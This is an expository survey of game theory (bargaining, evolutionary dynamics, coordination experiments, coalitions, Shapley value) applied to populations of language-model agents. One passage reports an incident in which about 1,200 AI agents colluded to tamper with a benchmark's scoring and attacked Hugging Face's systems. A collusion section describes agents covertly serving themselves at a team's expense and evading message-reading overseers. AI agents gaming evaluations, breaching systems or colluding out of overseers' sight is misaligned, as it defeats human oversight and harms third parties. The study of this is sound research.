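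Now suppose the second state doesn't know whether its rival's chance of winning is 60 or 80 percent. A strong rival, with the 80 percent chance, would fight rather than accept less than 70. The second state can offer 70 and keep 30 for certain. Or it can offer 50, which leaves it with 50 if the rival is weak and accepts, and 10 if the rival is strong and fights. The low offer is better on average whenever the rival is more likely to be weak than strong. A strong rival would like to reveal its strength, but a weak one would make the same claim, so the second state has little reason to believe it.

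Fearon's other explanation is that two states may be unable to commit to a settlement they both prefer. A state that expects to grow stronger cannot credibly promise not to demand better terms later, so its rival may prefer to fight now. Full information would not solve that problem or resolve a dispute over principles.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared how people, language models and agents that calculate the best move from probabilities bargain with private information. The calculating agents often refused offers, people made concessions out of fairness, and the language models accepted most offers. Total gains can be similar despite these differences, but a model that accepts most offers gives others a reason to offer it less.

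More capable models negotiate better. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply contracts, they captured more of the possible gains and were less likely to sign contracts that left them worse off than with no deal. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) found that strong models performed consistently at every price level, while weaker ones improved only on expensive items, where a wide range of prices suited both sides.

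## Which outcome does a population settle on when several are stable?

Bargaining solutions assume that players reason about which agreement to choose. Strategies can also spread with little reasoning, when people copy neighbours who are doing well or animals inherit their parents' behaviour. Evolutionary game theory models this process in a large population instead of between two players, and tracks which strategies become more common. When a game has several equilibria, the one a population settles on depends on its initial mix of strategies, how often its members make mistakes and who meets whom.

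### Replicator dynamics and evolutionary stability

The standard model is *replicator dynamics*, in which strategies that earn more than average spread. Suppose that members of a population meet in random pairs. Let *x* be the share who cooperate, and let *u* and *v* be the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors. The share of cooperators then changes at the rate

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(*u* − *v*).

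With the payoffs from the first section, the three main games behave differently:

| Game | Cooperators earn | Defectors earn | Cooperation spreads if | The population ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2*x* | 1 + 2*x* | Never | All defecting |
| Stag hunt | 2*x* | 1 + 0.5*x* | *x* is above 2/3 | All cooperating or all defecting |
| Chicken | 1 + *x* | 3*x* | *x* is below 1/2 | Half cooperating |

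In the prisoner's dilemma, defectors always earn 1 point more than cooperators, so even if 99 percent of the population starts by cooperating, cooperation dies out and the average payoff falls from 1.99 to 1. In the stag hunt, a population that starts with 70 percent cooperators ends up cooperating, and one that starts with 60 percent ends up defecting. In chicken, the rarer strategy earns more, so the population settles at half cooperators and half defectors, with an average payoff of 1.5.

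The biologist John Maynard Smith called a strategy *evolutionarily stable* if, when a whole population plays it, it earns strictly more than any mutant strategy that enters in small numbers. Defection is evolutionarily stable in the prisoner's dilemma, and both strategies are in the stag hunt. In chicken, the only evolutionarily stable strategy is to swerve half the time. A mutant that never swerves earns 1.5 against ordinary drivers, the same as they earn against each other. But two such mutants each get 0 when they meet, while an ordinary driver who meets one averages 0.5, so the mutants earn less overall.

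*An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) shows that when players meet in random pairs, every evolutionarily stable strategy is a best reply to itself, so two players who both use it are in a Nash equilibrium. Crawford also shows why it matters whether players can tell their roles apart. Two drivers who meet at a crossroads do well only if one goes and the other stops. If nothing distinguishes them, the population settles at half "go" and half "stop", and half of all meetings go wrong. A traffic light lets drivers adopt the rule "go on green, stop on red", which is evolutionarily stable and always works. The opposite rule would work just as well.

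In chicken, such a light works like the public coin toss described earlier, except that the population can learn to follow it without anyone agreeing to do so.

### How rare mistakes choose between equilibria

Skyrms asks how a population that hunts hare could switch to hunting stag. Under replicator dynamics it can't, because the first few stag hunters earn less than everyone else and disappear. Random mistakes can move the population to stag hunting, but they can also move it back.

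Suppose ten people play the stag hunt repeatedly. Each chooses the best reply to what the group did in the last round, but makes a mistake 5 percent of the time. If everyone has been defecting, at least seven must cooperate by mistake in the same round before cooperating becomes the best reply. This happens about once in 12 million rounds. If everyone has been cooperating, four mistaken defections in the same round are enough to make defecting the best reply, which happens about once in a thousand rounds. In the long run, defection is the group's normal choice in all but about one round in 12,500.

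In 1993 Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, published general versions of this argument. As mistakes become rarer, a population playing a two-by-two coordination game spends almost all its time at the risk-dominant equilibrium, even if everyone would be better off at the other one. Game theorists call an equilibrium selected this way *stochastically stable*.

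This sets a higher standard for remedies. In the first section, any penalty above 1 for exploiting a cooperator turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. The share of cooperators needed for cooperation to spread is 1 divided by the penalty, so the penalty must exceed 2 before random mistakes favour cooperation. Repetition can have the same effect if another round is likely enough. When that chance is 75 percent, grim trigger spreads against constant defection once a third of the population plays it, so mistakes favour grim trigger.

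However, a large population that mixes freely can stay at the equilibrium where it started for so long that the long-run outcome may not matter in practice. In a group of 100 with the same error rate, 34 people would have to defect by mistake at once to end cooperation, which would happen less than once in a billion billion rounds.

### When it matters who meets whom

Change comes much faster when people deal only with their neighbours. Skyrms describes a model by Glenn Ellison in which players stand in a circle and, in the simplest case, each meets only the two people alongside. A player with one cooperating and one defecting neighbour defects, because half of their encounters are cooperative, less than the two thirds needed to make cooperating worthwhile. Two mistakes side by side can therefore spread defection around the whole circle, however large it is.

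A central figure can make the outcomes more equally likely. In another of Skyrms's models, everyone else interacts only with one "Huntsman", who changes strategy much less often than the others. If the Huntsman switches by chance in either direction, the rest will probably follow within two rounds, so the group spends about half its time hunting stag.

Local interaction can also help or hurt cooperation, depending on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators on a grid can form compact clusters and mostly meet each other. EvoLudo, an online tutorial by the mathematician Christoph Hauert, notes that clustering protects them from defectors only if the cost of cooperating is small compared with the benefit. Under one common model of how strategies spread, the benefit must exceed the cost multiplied by the number of neighbours. In the dilemma used here, cooperating costs a player 1 and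 gives the other player 2, so four neighbours would be too many.

In 2004 Hauert and Michael Doebeli reported that the same spatial structure often reduces cooperation in snowdrift, the biologists' name for chicken. Suppose cooperating with a defector pays 0.5 instead of 1. In a population that mixes freely, a third of the players cooperate, because a rare cooperator gets 0.5 from each meeting while the defectors mostly get 0 from each other. On a grid, a lone cooperator with four defecting neighbours gets 2 in total, but each of those neighbours gets 3. If players copy their highest-earning neighbour whenever that neighbour earns more than they do, the cooperator switches to defecting. Larger clusters of cooperators can do better, and the outcome depends on how players revise their strategies, so spatial structure sometimes increases cooperation in snowdrift too. But someone who mistakes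 chicken for a prisoner's dilemma could reduce cooperation by encouraging people to deal only with their neighbours.

Signals can help a minority of cooperators find each other in a stag hunt. A newcomer to a population of defectors might send a signal that nobody else uses, cooperate with anyone who returns it and defect against everyone else. The newcomer earns 1 against the defectors, as they do against each other, and 2 against others who use the signal, so the signal spreads. In the stag hunt, a cheat who learns the signal but defects gets 1.5 from a cooperator, less than the 2 that honest signallers get from each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, the cheat gets 3, so cheating spreads.

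Skyrms and Robin Pemantle studied players who learn which partners to seek out. Each player becomes more likely to return to a partner who has brought a good payoff. Stag hunters soon find other stag hunters, which leaves hare hunters to deal with each other. If players also occasionally copy whoever is doing best, everyone gradually takes up the stag hunt. This happens when players change partners faster than strategies. If players instead choose the best reply to their last partner, the group splits permanently into stag hunters and hare hunters who never meet.

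### Weakest-link experiments

A stag hunt becomes much harder when many people must all cooperate. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, studied this with a *weakest-link* game, in which the lowest effort in a group determines what everyone produces. Each student chose an effort from 1 to 7 and earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. Each earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned only 10 cents. Every outcome in which everyone chooses the same effort is an equilibrium, and all players prefer the one at 7.

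Groups of 14 to 16 students slid to the worst equilibrium. By the tenth round, 72 percent were choosing 1, according to Crawford. The students understood the game. When the researchers removed the cost of effort, 84 percent chose 7 immediately and 96 percent by the fifth round. Once the cost returned, 84 percent dropped to 1 within five rounds.

Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, combines these results with those of later experiments. The table gives the lowest effort in each group in the fifth round:

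| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest effort was 7 | Lowest effort was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

A player choosing between 7 and 1 should choose 7 only if there is at least an even chance that everyone else will. As in the repeated dilemma, extra players make that less likely. If players decide independently, each of the other 14 in a group of 15 must be about 95 percent likely to choose 7. Pairs did well partly because they stayed together. When students changed partners every round, their efforts drifted without a clear trend. In a pair, raising one's effort by a level gains 10 cents if the partner matches it and loses 10 cents otherwise, so the payoffs don't favour high or low effort.

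Crawford offers an evolutionary explanation for the slide. In a simpler version of the game, a whole population plays together, efforts are 1 or 2, and each player earns twice the lowest effort minus their own. If everyone chooses 2, each earns 2. A player who switches to 1 earns only 1, but the others then earn 0. Evolution favors strategies that earn more than the others, so low effort spreads. High effort is therefore a Nash equilibrium but not evolutionarily stable. Crawford adds that this can't be the whole explanation, because students, unlike genes, learn and anticipate.

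The result also depends on one person's low effort being able to reduce everyone else's payment. When payments depended on the group's median effort instead of the lowest, groups of nine nearly always settled at the median they started with.

Groups of ten can be too small to show how larger groups behave. In *Ten Isn't Large! Group Size and Coordination in a Large-Scale Experiment* (Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues, 2023), people decided whether to join a bank run. When leaving money in the bank was risky enough, larger groups always settled on the worse equilibrium, but groups of ten did not.

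Weber found that large groups could sometimes coordinate well if they started small. The groups began as pairs, which usually reached 7 easily, and gradually grew to 12 people. Of the nine groups whose newcomers had seen the group's earlier results, three were still at 7 when they reached full size, and three had fallen to 1. The three groups whose newcomers had not seen the earlier results all fell to 1 by the time they had eight members. All five groups that started with 12 people also fell to 1.

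Letting people choose their partners worked better. In *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2011) had groups of 8 and 24 play the game for 30 rounds. In one version, two people interacted only if both agreed to, and each person's earnings rose with the number of others they interacted with. Groups in this version quickly reached the best outcome, with everyone choosing 7 and interacting with everyone else. When people couldn't choose their partners, no group of 24 coordinated efficiently.

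At first, people who chose high effort excluded those who chose low effort, even though this often cost them money. The excluded people then raised their effort, and exclusion became unnecessary. In theory, choosing partners makes coordination harder, because it adds many equilibria in which the group splits into cliques. The experiment fits Skyrms and Pemantle's model better than it fits this prediction. *Free neighborhood choice boosts socially optimal outcomes in stag-hunt coordination problem* reports similar results for a stag hunt.

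### Cooperation across generations of language models

Large groups of AI agents already interact outside such games. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) cites a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents worked together to tamper with a benchmark's scoring and, in doing so, successfully attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Populations of agents also change over time, because developers and users keep the agents that perform well and replace the others. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists this selection pressure among seven factors that can make groups of AI agents fail.

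Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested whether cooperation would grow under selection. Twelve agents, all running on the same language model, started with 10 units each. In each round, half of them could donate to a partner, who received twice what the donor gave up. An agent does best in any single round by keeping everything, and no two agents met twice, so an agent could benefit from donating only through its reputation. Donors saw how much their partner had last given, how much the recipient of that donation had given before that, and so on for up to three rounds.

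In theory, helping only those with a good reputation is stable against simple free riders if *qb* > *c*, where *b* is the benefit to the recipient, *c* is the cost to the donor and *q* is the chance that the donor knows the recipient's reputation. Since the benefit was twice the cost, donors would have to know the recipient's reputation more than half the time. A second kind of free rider helps everyone and leaves others to refuse help to selfish players. If these players take over, selfish players can return. Preventing this requires a more elaborate norm, under which refusing to help someone with a bad reputation does not damage one's own.

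After 12 rounds, the richer half of the agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the process continued for ten generations. On average, donations rose among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those running on GPT-4o, while Gemini 1.5 Flash showed little lasting change. But cooperation grew in only three of the five Claude runs. In those three, first-generation agents gave away an average of 50, 53 and 54 percent of their resources, compared with 44 and 47 percent in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect a threshold like the one in the stag hunt, although five runs are too few to establish it.

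The remedy of letting agents pay to reduce a partner's resources made Claude agents richer but Gemini agents much poorer. Claude agents used the option in 0.06 percent of encounters, compared with 14 percent for Gemini agents.

The rise in cooperation may not have come from selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Each model may have shifted strategies toward its existing bias, regardless of which had earned the most. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses this problem by adding a control group in which strategies pass between generations without selection. Its agents also don't know the rules of their market, so they can't reason their way to a good strategy.

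### Conventions and committed minorities

A population can settle on a convention without selection. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 LLM agents play a pure coordination game in random pairs. Agents gained 100 points each if they named the same letter and lost 50 each if they did not. They remembered only their last five encounters and did not know they belonged to a group. Every group still settled on a single letter, in about 15 rounds for three of the four models.

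Some letters won far more often than others, even when individual agents had no preference at the start. With the letters Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 were equally likely to pick either in their first encounter. But after two mismatches, an agent whose last partner had said M switched to M 85 percent of the time, while one whose last partner had said Q switched to Q only 45 percent of the time. These differences build up as agents respond to each other, until the whole group uses M.

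Testing one agent, or even a small group, can therefore mislead us about what a large group will do. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) recorded how four models respond to every possible memory, then used those responses to simulate groups of many sizes. Given the words "straight" and "gay", a single Llama agent prefers "straight", but groups of six or more tend to settle on "gay". In small groups, chance events early on often decide which word the group adopts. Above a certain size, all groups that reach agreement settle on the same word. That size was two agents for one combination of model and words and about 10,000 for another. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that in groups of 20 to 500 agents, the majority's influence stayed the same or grew slightly with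 group size, while the effect of the agents' own bias tended to shrink.

A few stubborn agents can also overturn an established convention. Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents who always used the alternative letter. Depending on the model and the letter, these agents had to make up between 2 and 67 percent of the group before everyone else switched. In a comparable experiment with people, the figure was about 25 percent. Some conventions among Llama 3.1 agents collapsed with no stubborn agents at all, so they were not stable.

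The number of stubborn agents needed to overturn a convention depends on where they sit in the network. Passaro and colleagues placed up to 100,000 simulated agents on networks and measured the share needed in networks of 10,000. On the most uneven network, the median was 3 percent when the stubborn agents held the best-connected positions, 16 percent when their positions were random and 35 percent when they held the least-connected ones. For most models, conventions were easier to overturn on networks than in groups where anyone could meet anyone, but Llama's preferred conventions were harder to overturn on networks.

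The network sometimes changed which convention the agents settled on. When GPT-4o agents chose between "she" and "he", they nearly always settled on "she" if they could all meet each other, but always settled on "he" in a sparse network of 100,000 agents.

In these simulations, models from 2024 and early 2025 choose between two words, with a memory of five encounters. According to *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), language models are still unreliable stand-ins for people in social simulations. This matters less for studying how AI agents themselves behave, but models differ so much that it is hard to predict what newer ones will do.

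Well-connected agents can influence cooperation as well as conventions. In Qiu's *NetworkGames* (2025), 50 agents with assigned personalities played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their network neighbours. Cooperation was highest on a regular grid-like network and fell as random long-distance links replaced local ones. On a network with a few hubs, changing the personalities of the best-connected tenth of the agents raised the cooperation rate from 28 to 67 percent.

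## What do models of coalitions add?

So far, we have considered players who break agreements one at a time. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, but several may still gain by changing together. For example, two of three developers who share a research programme may drop the third and carry on. *Cooperative game theory* covers such cases. It assumes that any group can make a binding agreement, and is used to work out which groups will form and how they will divide the gains. Despite the name, its players are as self-interested as those in other games.

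A *coalition* is any set of players, from a single player to everyone. The *characteristic function*, written *v*, gives the total that each coalition can earn on its own. It replaces the payoff matrix, so the model no longer includes the players' separate moves. *A Mechanism for Mutual Fairness in Cooperative Games with Replicable Resources* (2025) uses such a function for groups that pool data, for instance to train an AI model. Data in a rare language may add much more to the total than data similar to what the group already holds.

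### Three developers

Suppose that developers A, B and C each earn nothing alone, but any two can earn 60 together and all three can earn 72. If all three work together and split the earnings equally, each gets 24. But A and B could leave and get 30 each. C, left with nothing, can then offer B 35 to form a pair and keep 25. A can respond by offering C 30 and keeping 30, which leaves B with nothing, and so on.

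However the 72 is divided, some pair would gain by leaving. To prevent this, each of the three pairs must get at least 60 between them. These requirements add up to 180 and count each developer twice, so the total would have to be at least 90.

The *core* is the set of divisions under which no coalition could make all its members better off by leaving. *On the Existence and Complexity of Core-Stable Data Exchanges* (2025) describes core stability as the cooperative counterpart of Nash equilibrium. Here the core is empty. In the 1960s, Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley each found a general test for whether a core exists. The core is empty exactly when the players could earn more in total by dividing their time among coalitions than by all working together full time. If each developer spent half its time with each of the other two, the three pairs would earn 90 in total, which is more than the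 72 all three would earn together.

The *Shapley value* is a rule for dividing the total by contribution. Imagine the players joining one at a time in random order, with each receiving whatever its arrival adds. Player *i*'s share is the average over all orders:

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

where *n* is the number of players and the sum covers every coalition *S* that does not include *i*. In the example, the first developer to arrive adds 0, the second 60 and the third 12. Each developer is equally likely to arrive in any position, so each gets 72/3 = 24.

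*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) lists three properties of the Shapley value: players who contribute equally get equal shares, players who add nothing get nothing, and the shares add up to the total. The Shapley value is the only rule with these three properties and a fourth: when two separate games are combined, each player's share is the sum of its shares in the two games.

Whether the Shapley division is stable depends on how much the third developer adds:

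| All three earn | Shapley value | Any pair then holds | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 24 each | 48 | Empty |
| 90 | 30 each | 60 | Only 30 each |
| 120 | 40 each | 80 | Any division that gives nobody more than 60 |

A stable division can be very unequal. At 120, a division of 60, 60 and 0 is also in the core, because the developer with nothing cannot offer either of the others more than the 60 it already has.

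A fair division can also be unstable even when a stable one exists. Suppose that A owns the only chips and earns 60 with B, with C or with both, while B and C earn nothing without A. The Shapley value gives A 40 and the others 10 each. A and B then get 50 together, but they could earn 60 without C. The only division in the core gives A everything, because B and C can each keep offering to take less than the other until neither gets anything.

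In a two-player game, the only smaller group is a single player, so if the two earn more together than apart, some division of the earnings suits them both. Three developers who earn 72 together earn more in total than they could in any other grouping, but a pair can still do better by leaving. When two developers leave to cooperate with each other, the third loses its entire share.

### Dividing credit among learning agents

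Most recent uses of these ideas in AI concern how to assign credit among agents. When a team of agents trains on a single shared reward, an agent that did well may be penalized for another's mistake. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, a method for training a planner that assigns subtasks to workers. SHARP rewards agents partly for their own contributions. It averaged 32.56 points on four tests of question answering and web research, compared with 30.81 for the best rival method.

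SHARP only approximates the Shapley value, by removing one worker at a time from a finished run and checking whether the answer changes. In the three-developer example, this method would credit each developer with 12 instead of 24 when the total is 72, and with 60 instead of 40 when the total is 120. In the chip example, it would give B and C no credit, although A needs one of them. SHARP's result supports rewarding individual contributions, but not using the Shapley value in particular.

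*Cooperative Game-Theoretic Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via the Core* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the core instead. Since the core may be empty, the method lets every coalition receive up to ε less than its value and finds the smallest ε that allows a division of the total. With a total of 72, ε is 12 and each developer gets 24.

In one example, two agents try new actions and the team scores 5 points less than usual. The first agent's action would have gained 5 points if the other had behaved normally, while the second agent's would have lost 5. Ordinary shared credit penalizes both. With ε at 2.5, the first agent gets a credit of 2.5 and the second a penalty of 7.5, so the first keeps exploring its helpful action. The method beat its rivals on nearly all the tests, which included StarCraft battles and simulated football. The number of coalitions doubles with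 each added agent, so in practice the method uses only a sample of them.

These agents share a goal and can't leave the team, so the core serves here as a rule for giving feedback. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) is closer to the original problem because it uses Shapley values to set payments between language-model agents that each pursue their own reward.

### Alliances between competing developers

Few papers model coalitions of AI developers or states. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies how fast firms develop AI when going too fast risks disaster, but it models only two firms, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models only two states. With two players, neither model can show whether some parties to an agreement would break away together, or how the agreement would affect a third developer. Yet *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation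 of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition of states led by the United States and China. Fudenberg and Koh also mention critics who fear that government intervention to slow AI would mainly protect the profits of established firms, which is a worry about outsiders.

*The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets* (Tang, Ray Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to filling the gap. In its model, firms can pool data to make better predictions, but they compete for the same customers. A coalition's earnings therefore depend on what outsiders do, which an ordinary characteristic function leaves out. The model assumes that a group that breaks away expects the worst, which is that all the other firms will pool all their data.

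Suppose three firms have one unit of data each, and a firm's accuracy equals the amount of data it can use. If all customers go to the most accurate firm and tied firms split the market equally, full sharing gives each firm a third of the market. Two firms that share only with each other get half each. No group of firms can then make all its members better off, so this arrangement is stable, although customers would get better predictions if all three shared. Tang and colleagues prove that a winner-take-all market always has some stable arrangement.

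Stability can disappear when customers respond more gradually, as when market shares are proportional to accuracy. Two firms that pool their data then get 40 percent each and leave the third with 20. The third can offer one of them all its data in return for only half of that firm's, which raises the partner's share to 44 percent and its own to 33. The firm left out can reply with an even more generous offer. No arrangement is stable, because if two firms have less than 40 percent each, they can both gain by pooling their data with each other. Otherwise one firm has at most 20 percent and can win a partner away from the other firm.

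If allied firms have to split their revenue equally, a stable arrangement is again guaranteed to exist, because lopsided offers no longer attract firms, but in this example it still leaves one firm out. The model also doesn't include the dangers of AI, so it can help predict which alliances would last but not whether they would be safe.

Regulators already have to consider the firms an alliance excludes. ProMarket, a competition policy publication, discusses an alliance whose members share an AI model to make their systems more resilient. Members might also use the model to improve their products and gain a head start over excluded rivals. Companies can ask the US Department of Justice to review such a plan in advance.

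Research on other kinds of contest suggests that alliances need more than a shared prize. *Alliances and Technological Partnerships in Contests* (Dollinger, 2024) finds that no alliance is stable unless competitors can also form partnerships that lower the cost of their efforts.

### How language-model agents form groups

Voting rules affect whether a subgroup can gain at an outsider's expense. In Ali (2026), *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, copies of GPT-4.1 represented three groups in 12 games with conflicting interests, each played in two versions. One representative proposed a plan, all three voted, and each group got a fallback payoff if the plan failed. Under majority rule, 15 of the 24 proposals passed, all at one group's expense. When all three had to agree, only two passed, and both benefited everyone.

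A veto protects the outsider, but it does not ensure that anyone proposes a better plan. In one later game, played by a Qwen model, the fallback payoffs were 41, 42 and 42. The second representative asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60. The first instead offered one worth 77, 33 and 71, the second vetoed it, and everyone got the fallback. Across 60 such games, the groups reached a mutually beneficial agreement 6 times. When the proposer also saw how many groups would gain from each plan, they reached one 31 times. A proposer choosing at random would offer such a plan about as often, since two of the four plans benefited everyone.

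In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) let agents choose their own groups, which they report earlier work on language models had largely neglected. Six agents, running on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, sorted themselves into teams to answer questions. Larger teams covered more skills but were harder to coordinate. When the agents only stated their preferences, 41.8 percent of trials ended with no agent preferring to switch teams. Step-by-step reasoning raised this to 58.4 percent, and a prompt that walked agents through each team's skills, likely performance and difficulty of coordinating raised it to 73.2 percent.

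Guo and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to consistency. An agent that gives the same answer each time can settle, even if its answer is wrong. Their measure covers only agents who switch alone, so it does not show whether a group would have left together. The models also date from 2024.

### Collusion

People outside a coalition sometimes want to prevent it from succeeding. Hammond and colleagues define AI *collusion* as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. In the standard case of collusion, firms together keep prices high at their customers' expense. The firms may be playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but their customers are better off if all the firms defect.

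Petrol stations in Germany began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017. Hammond and colleagues describe a study by Assad and colleagues in which adoption increased profit margins by 9 percent in markets with competition and by 28 percent in markets with just two competitors. The evidence comes from prices rather than any record of an agreement, and the algorithms may have learned to keep prices high without being told to.

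Several methods for making AI safe also depend on AI systems not cooperating, for example when one model checks another's work. Repeated dealings, private messages and readable code can remedy failed cooperation, but they can also help systems collude. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) looked for subgroups of agents that served themselves at their team's expense. Agents sometimes planned to collude but didn't, while others gained an advantage without sending any suspicious messages. An overseer who reads only messages would therefore raise false alarms and miss real cases.

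### Where the binding agreements come from

The main objection to cooperative game theory is that it assumes the players will keep their agreements, when often nothing can make them. Assigning a pair a value of 60 in the characteristic function presupposes that neither partner will cheat. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) notes that countries are sovereign and no higher authority can impose an agreement on them. The same is true of an AI agreement between states. Rival companies can sign contracts, but competition law may forbid the ones they want.

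In the early 1950s, Nash proposed to answer this objection by deriving agreements from ordinary non-cooperative games, in which players make offers, accept, refuse and leave in their own interest. Economists call this the *Nash program*. Grabisch and colleagues take a similar approach, in which countries start from any coalition and join or leave in sequence until nobody moves. The Shapley value determines how members share the gains. Zhu (2026), in *Exit-and-Join Dynamics and Equilibrium in Continuum Cooperative Games*, develops a theory of such moves for very large populations.

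Repeated play can enforce an agreement between two players, but a third player complicates this. Suppose A and B each earn 30 per round, and a player who cheats gets 45 once and then loses its partner. If the cheater earns nothing afterwards, honesty earns at least as much on average as cheating when the chance of another round is at least one third. But if A can cheat B and then earn 30 a round with C, A always earns more by cheating. The agreement between A and B then holds only if C also refuses to deal with known cheaters.

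When a model derives coalitions from individual moves, its predictions also depend on details that a characteristic function omits, such as who makes the first offer and whether members can leave later. Ali cites experiments in which changing how people made offers changed who benefited. A model of an agreement between AI developers would therefore need to specify how they negotiate as well as what each group could earn.

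## How do AI agents play these games?

How a language model plays depends heavily on how the game is described to it. Nearly all recent models defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma when they are shown only a table of payoffs. Some of those models cooperate almost every time when the same ranking of outcomes is presented in a story about weapons or patients. Researchers have also found that a remedy that helps in one game can cause disasters in another, as the theory predicts.

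### Advice in high-stakes stories

Cobben and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write 1,535 high-stakes scenarios for a benchmark that matches AI risks to games. In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must choose between accepting verifiable limits on autonomous weapons and speeding up their deployment, while a rival state faces the same choice. The minister narrates the story and ranks the outcomes without using numbers. The model being tested reads the story and recommends a move, then does the same for the rival's version without seeing its first answer. The model passes if its two recommendations together produce the highest total payoff.

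The 15 models succeeded in 61 percent of cases on average, with large differences between games and between models:

| Game | Scenarios | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 490 | 47% | 2% (Grok 4.1 Fast) | 98% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Battle of the sexes | 141 | 47% | 23% (GPT-5 Nano) | 68% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Stag hunt | 317 | 57% | 20% (Grok 4.1 Fast) | 85% (Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3 8B) |
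| Chicken | 379 | 77% | 36% (Qwen3 8B) | 92% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Pure coordination | 180 | 80% | 50% (Qwen3 30B) | 92% (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro) |

The remaining 28 scenarios were a check, in which one move was best for everybody, and the models nearly always found it.

In the battle of the sexes, the models matched slightly less often on average than two players tossing coins, who would match half the time. This is because two copies of a model often both choose the option their own side prefers. Pairing different models raised the success rate in this game by 6 points, because one of them was more likely to give way. In pure coordination games, the models did much better than chance, partly by choosing whichever option came first. When the researchers shuffled the options, success fell by 10.5 points on average.

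In the stag hunt, the models advised both sides to cooperate in 57 percent of cases and to play safe in 19 percent. In nearly all the rest, one side cooperated alone and got the worst payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, 47 percent of cases were mutual cooperation, 32 percent were mutual defection and about 21 percent were exploitation. Even copies of one model can disagree, because each reads the story from a different side.

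More capable models did not reliably do better. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, succeeded in 72 percent of all scenarios, compared with 63 percent for GPT-5.2 and 46 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. These gaps are too large to be chance, since a model's score typically changed by only 1.6 points when the researchers repeated part of the test.

Pairing a cooperative model with a copy of itself overstates how well it would do with other models. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 88 percent of scenarios with its copy but only 67 percent with other models, mostly because they defected in the prisoner's dilemma. Cobben and colleagues could calculate the second figure by combining existing answers because no model was told which model it was playing with.

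### Why the same model cooperates in one test and defects in another

*CoopEval* (2026) seems to contradict these results. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues tested six models on four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Every recent model defected almost every time, whether or not it reasoned before answering. Only GPT-4o, from 2024, cooperated about half the time in most games. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models that defected, had reached mutual cooperation in 75 percent of the dilemmas that Cobben and colleagues wrote.

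The two studies differ in how they presented the game. Tewolde and colleagues described the payoffs without a realistic story and told each model to maximize its own points. Cobben and colleagues found that removing the story is enough to end most cooperation. They showed 14 of their models the same 490 dilemmas as bare tables, with the moves labelled "Action A" and "Action B":

| Model | Mutual cooperation with a story | With a bare table |
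|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 0% |

Of the 14 models, only GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B still cooperated to any noticeable extent.

Adding numbers while keeping the story had a smaller effect. In the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, success fell by 10.6 points on average. It fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 family and a few other models, and hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o.

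Bare tables make some games harder and others easier. Success in pure coordination rose by 18 points, probably because "Action A" is an obvious focal point. Success barely changed in chicken and fell by 23 points in the battle of the sexes, where Claude Opus 4.5 dropped from 68 percent to 11 percent.

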